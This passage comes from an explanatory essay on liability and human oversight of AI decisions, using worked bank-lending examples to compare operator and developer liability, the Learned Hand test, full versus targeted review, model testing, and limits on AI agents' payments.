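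In the plotted example, a risky decision earns the operator 4. If conditions turn out badly, which happens 30% of the time, the decision causes 20 in harm to other people and the operator loses 4 in reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of the AI's fabrications. With these values, a liable operator ignores an AI that is right less than about 57% of the time, checks one that is right 57% to 95% of the time, and follows a more accurate one without checking. Developer liability produces the larger total gain once the AI's accuracy, before the developer improves it, reaches about 83%. The best liability rule can therefore change as the technology improves, even while checking still has some value.

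Better checking can also make the AI worse. If the operator will catch 80% of fabrications, a liable developer pays for only a fifth of the harm those fabrications would otherwise cause, and so has less reason to prevent them. De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the operator has checked. Operators then check too much, sometimes only to make the developer pay for the harm.

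The two models' results differ mainly because of what the buyer can see. When De Chiara and colleagues let buyers observe accuracy, operator liability again produces the right investment and the right amount of checking. Reliable, published error rates might therefore do more good than moving liability from one company to another.

Both models treat a bank and its staff as a single operator that buys the AI, checks its output and pays for the harm. In practice, the bank pays the damages while a loan officer checks the output, and Polinsky and Shavell's example showed why a sanction on the employer may not make the employee careful.

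### How much oversight the Learned Hand test requires

Courts also need a way to decide how much care is enough. Many American courts use the Learned Hand test, named after the judge who proposed it. A precaution is due if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. The deterrence condition predicts what someone will do when facing a given sanction, whereas the Hand test determines what they ought to do given the harm to everyone.

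In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies the test to human oversight and finds the burden (B) hard to define. A hospital may buy an AI because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see. Doctors cannot verify its output however hard they try, so B approaches infinity and the test arguably excuses them.

Htin would put more of the duty on the hospital and the developer. The hospital would have to design the doctor's role around what people can actually do, and train doctors on the AI's failures. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This is sensible where one developer can expose errors more easily than thousands of customers can search for them. But such standards mostly specify procedures, so a developer could comply and still sell an AI that is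 often wrong.

Some of the numbers for the test could come from the AI. *Operational Agency* (2026) would treat a developer as knowing about any risk identified in the AI's logs or internal assessments. That would help victims prove negligence, but it would also give developers a reason to record less, the same problem Arlen and Kraakman found with corporate monitoring.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a version of the comparison for reviewers who make mistakes. Review pays only if

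P(output is correct) < 1 − r − C / L

where C is the cost of reviewing a case, L the loss from a wrong decision and r the chance that the decision is wrong after review. Because r includes correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changed, the formula counts the harm that review does as well as the harm it prevents.

### One hundred thousand loan decisions

The following figures are illustrative. A bank's AI makes 100,000 loan decisions a year, of which 3% are wrong. Each wrong outcome causes €2,000 of harm, so the total harm is €6 million a year. Reviewing a case costs €5, and reviewers catch 30% of the errors and wrongly override 0.5% of the correct decisions.

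If the bank reviews every case, the reviewers correct 900 errors, which prevents €1.8 million of harm. They also introduce 485 new errors, which cause €0.97 million of harm, and their work costs €0.5 million. The net gain is €0.33 million. Lonkar's formula gives the same answer. After review, 2.585% of decisions are wrong. Allowing for the cost of review, it is worthwhile if the AI is right less than 97.165% of the time, and the AI is right 97% of the time.

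Instead of hiring reviewers, the head of lending could spend €400,000 of the bank's money on testing the model before launch. Suppose the testing halves the errors, which saves €3 million.

| | Wrong outcomes | Cost to the bank | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review or testing | 3,000 | None | None |
| Review every case | 2,585 | €0.5m | €0.33m |
| Test the model | 1,500 | €0.4m | €2.6m |
| Test, then review every case | About 1,540 | €0.9m | About €2.0m |

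Once the bank has tested the model, reviewing every case loses €0.585 million, because the reviewers have half as many errors to find and slightly more correct outputs to change wrongly. Under the Hand test, a court should therefore find the manager negligent for not testing, but not for declining to add full review afterwards.

Testing costs the manager personally, because it delays the launch and loses them a €20,000 bonus, while most of the savings go to applicants. Suppose the law imposes an €80,000 sanction that the manager can avoid by taking reasonable steps, which here means testing. The threat changes the manager's decision only if

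probability of the sanction × €80,000 ≥ €20,000

so the probability has to be at least 25%. If regulators also mistakenly sanctioned 5% of the managers who had tested, it would have to be at least 30%, because only the difference between the two risks rewards testing.

A 25% chance of being sanctioned looks optimistic, since British regulators took seven years to fine anyone for failing to take reasonable steps, although nobody knows how many managers had failed to take them. If the chance were 1%, an effective sanction would have to be as bad for the manager as losing €2 million. The bank could solve the problem far more cheaply by not cutting the bonus, and a corporate fine might persuade it to do that. If testing removed a 10% risk of a €6 million fine, it would save the bank €600,000 in expected fines, which is more than testing costs.

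### When the ranking reverses

With a single manager, liability achieves nothing at a 24% chance of a sanction and saves €2.6 million at 25%. Real managers differ, so the effect would be more gradual. Suppose the bonuses that managers at many similar banks would lose by testing are spread evenly between nothing and €40,000. At a 10% chance of a sanction, the expected sanction is €8,000, enough to make a fifth of them test. The average gain per bank is then €0.52 million, more than full review achieves.

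The table shows how likely a sanction would have to be for managers' liability to do as much good, on average, as a rule requiring banks to review every case. The false override rate is fixed at 0.5%.

| Catch rate | Gain from reviewing every case | Chance of a sanction needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Loss of €0.27m | None, since review does harm |
| 30% | €0.33m | 6% |
| 40% | €0.93m | 18% |
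| 50% | €1.53m | 29% |
| 60% | €2.13m | 41% |
| 70% | €2.73m | Liability cannot match it |

Review breaks even at a catch rate of 24.5% and overtakes testing at about 68%. Participants in the automation experiments had catch rates above and below these thresholds, depending mostly on the type of error. A bank might do best with reviewers if its AI mainly mistypes figures, and better with testing if its AI misapplies lending rules.

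The result is even more sensitive to false overrides. At the original catch rate of 30%, the gain from review disappears if reviewers wrongly override 0.67% of correct outputs instead of 0.5%. If they override 2%, review loses about €2.6 million.

In this example, review is worthwhile only if it costs no more than €8.30 a case. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the cost of checking, more than the frequency of errors, determines whether an organisation can afford to review everything an AI produces. An officer can compare a salary figure with a payslip in seconds, but judging whether a self-employed baker can repay a loan may take nearly as long as making the decision from scratch.

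The benefit of testing is also uncertain. If it removed only 12% of the errors instead of half, it would do no more good than full review. Some experimental evidence favours improving the AI over checking it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compared drafts from a cheaper AI, reviewed by a second AI, with unreviewed drafts from a better model. No errors got through in either case, but the reviewed drafts cost 2.2 times as much. The comparison covered only 20 sets of work and no human reviewers.

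Making the reviewers themselves liable would help only if it did not lead them to reject too many correct outputs. If liability raised the share of errors they caught from 30% to 60%, the benefit would disappear once they overrode more than about 1.4% of correct outputs.

Liability can also lead a manager to hire reviewers whom the bank doesn't need. After testing, full review does €0.585 million more harm than good, but the bank and its applicants bear that loss, not the manager. If having reviewers made the bank look careful and so lowered the manager's chance of a sanction by two percentage points, it would be worth €1,600 to the manager. A regulator could prevent this by asking for measured catch rates and false overrides, and by giving no credit for merely having reviewers.

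### Reviewing the riskiest tenth

The bank can review only the riskiest cases instead of all or none of them. Suppose the riskiest 10% of cases contain 60% of the 1,500 errors that remain after testing. Reviewers who check those 10,000 cases catch 270 errors and introduce about 45, at a cost of €50,000. The gain is about €0.4 million, which brings the total gain from testing and review to €3 million.

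This result holds under much worse assumptions. Targeted review would still be worth its cost with a catch rate of only 8%, or if the riskiest tenth of cases contained 17% of the errors instead of 60%. Even if the bank did no testing, reviewing the riskiest tenth would gain about €0.95 million, nearly three times as much as reviewing every case. A law that requires a person to review every decision can therefore prevent a bank from using its reviewers well.

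Reviewers can save even more time if they know where to look within a file. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated pre-payment reviews of American food-benefit cases. A statistical score ranked the cases by risk, and an AI flagged discrepancies, such as wages that did not match a payslip. Using the ranking alone cost about seven times as much as using it with the flags.

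The saving depends on how well the flags work, which Chohlas-Wood had to assume. In the simulation, the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect from the documents, and 80% of its flags are right. A reviewer takes five minutes to check a flag and corrects a real error 80% of the time. Without flags, a reviewer takes ten minutes to search one part of a file and succeeds half the time. The AI can't flag income that an applicant never disclosed, so some risky cases without flags still need a search.

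*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the riskiest cases are not always the best ones to review, and that an organisation should also consider whether the reviewer can do anything about the error, how much harm it would cause and what resources the review would take. In the paper's test, ranking cases this way did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure when reviewers could see a fifth of the outputs, and better on another. A bank might follow this advice by sending unclear payslips to its officers and suspected faults in the model to its technical staff.

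### Harms that the example leaves out

A bank can compensate someone for a wrongly refused loan, but no payment can reverse a death. When an error could be fatal, the threat of liability may still make people careful, but it can't help the victim afterwards, so catching the error in time is worth far more. If a wrong output would cause a loss of €3 million, a €50 review pays for itself if it prevents one such error in every 60,000 cases and introduces none.

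Testing alone gives less assurance here because, as Lonkar emphasises, even a perfect test result leaves some risk. If 1,000 randomly chosen test cases contain no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 300 errors in 100,000 decisions. That risk is a reason to require both testing and a reviewer who can stop the output when decisions are irreversible.

Other harms are too large for the liable party to pay. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance each year of causing €500 million of damage. Removing the risk is worth €5 million a year to society, but a company with €20 million in assets would spend at most €200,000 a year to remove it, however large the fine. De Chiara and colleagues note that their conclusions would change if a party could not pay, and that regulation in advance might then be necessary. A regulator could require proof of safety before launch, or enough insurance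 to cover the damage.

Some errors are visible only in aggregate, so reviewing individual files can't substitute for comparing error rates across groups. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 6% of sound self-employed applicants and 2% of other sound applicants. An officer who handles 20 sound self-employed applicants a week would see about one wrongful refusal among them. Across 10,000 such applicants, there would be 600 wrongful refusals instead of the 200 expected at the other applicants' rate, and anyone who audited a large enough sample would notice the difference.

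A regulator may be best placed to find a fault in a model that many banks use, since each bank sees only its own applicants. Shavell extended his model to cover a danger that only the regulator knows about. In his example, parties expect the hidden danger to add $10,000 to the harm from an accident. If it actually adds $20,000, the best required spending on care rises from $70 to $81, even with liability in place. If it adds nothing, no requirement is needed. A regulator could also tell the banks about the fault, unless the information is too technical for them to use.

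AI agents may act faster than people can review their actions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs ten seconds for each, reviewing one day's actions would take nearly 28 hours. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that people should review only critical decisions and let agents open websites or send emails with less oversight. It adds that companies have strong economic reasons to remove human supervisors altogether.

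Somebody still has to decide which actions are critical, and many small steps can add up to a harmful result. An agent allowed to pay €100 without approval could pay €100,000 in 1,000 payments. A daily limit on total payments would stop this, as would a delay before any payment becomes final. The bank has to set such limits before the agent starts work, when a named manager has time to test them and the authority to refuse the launch.
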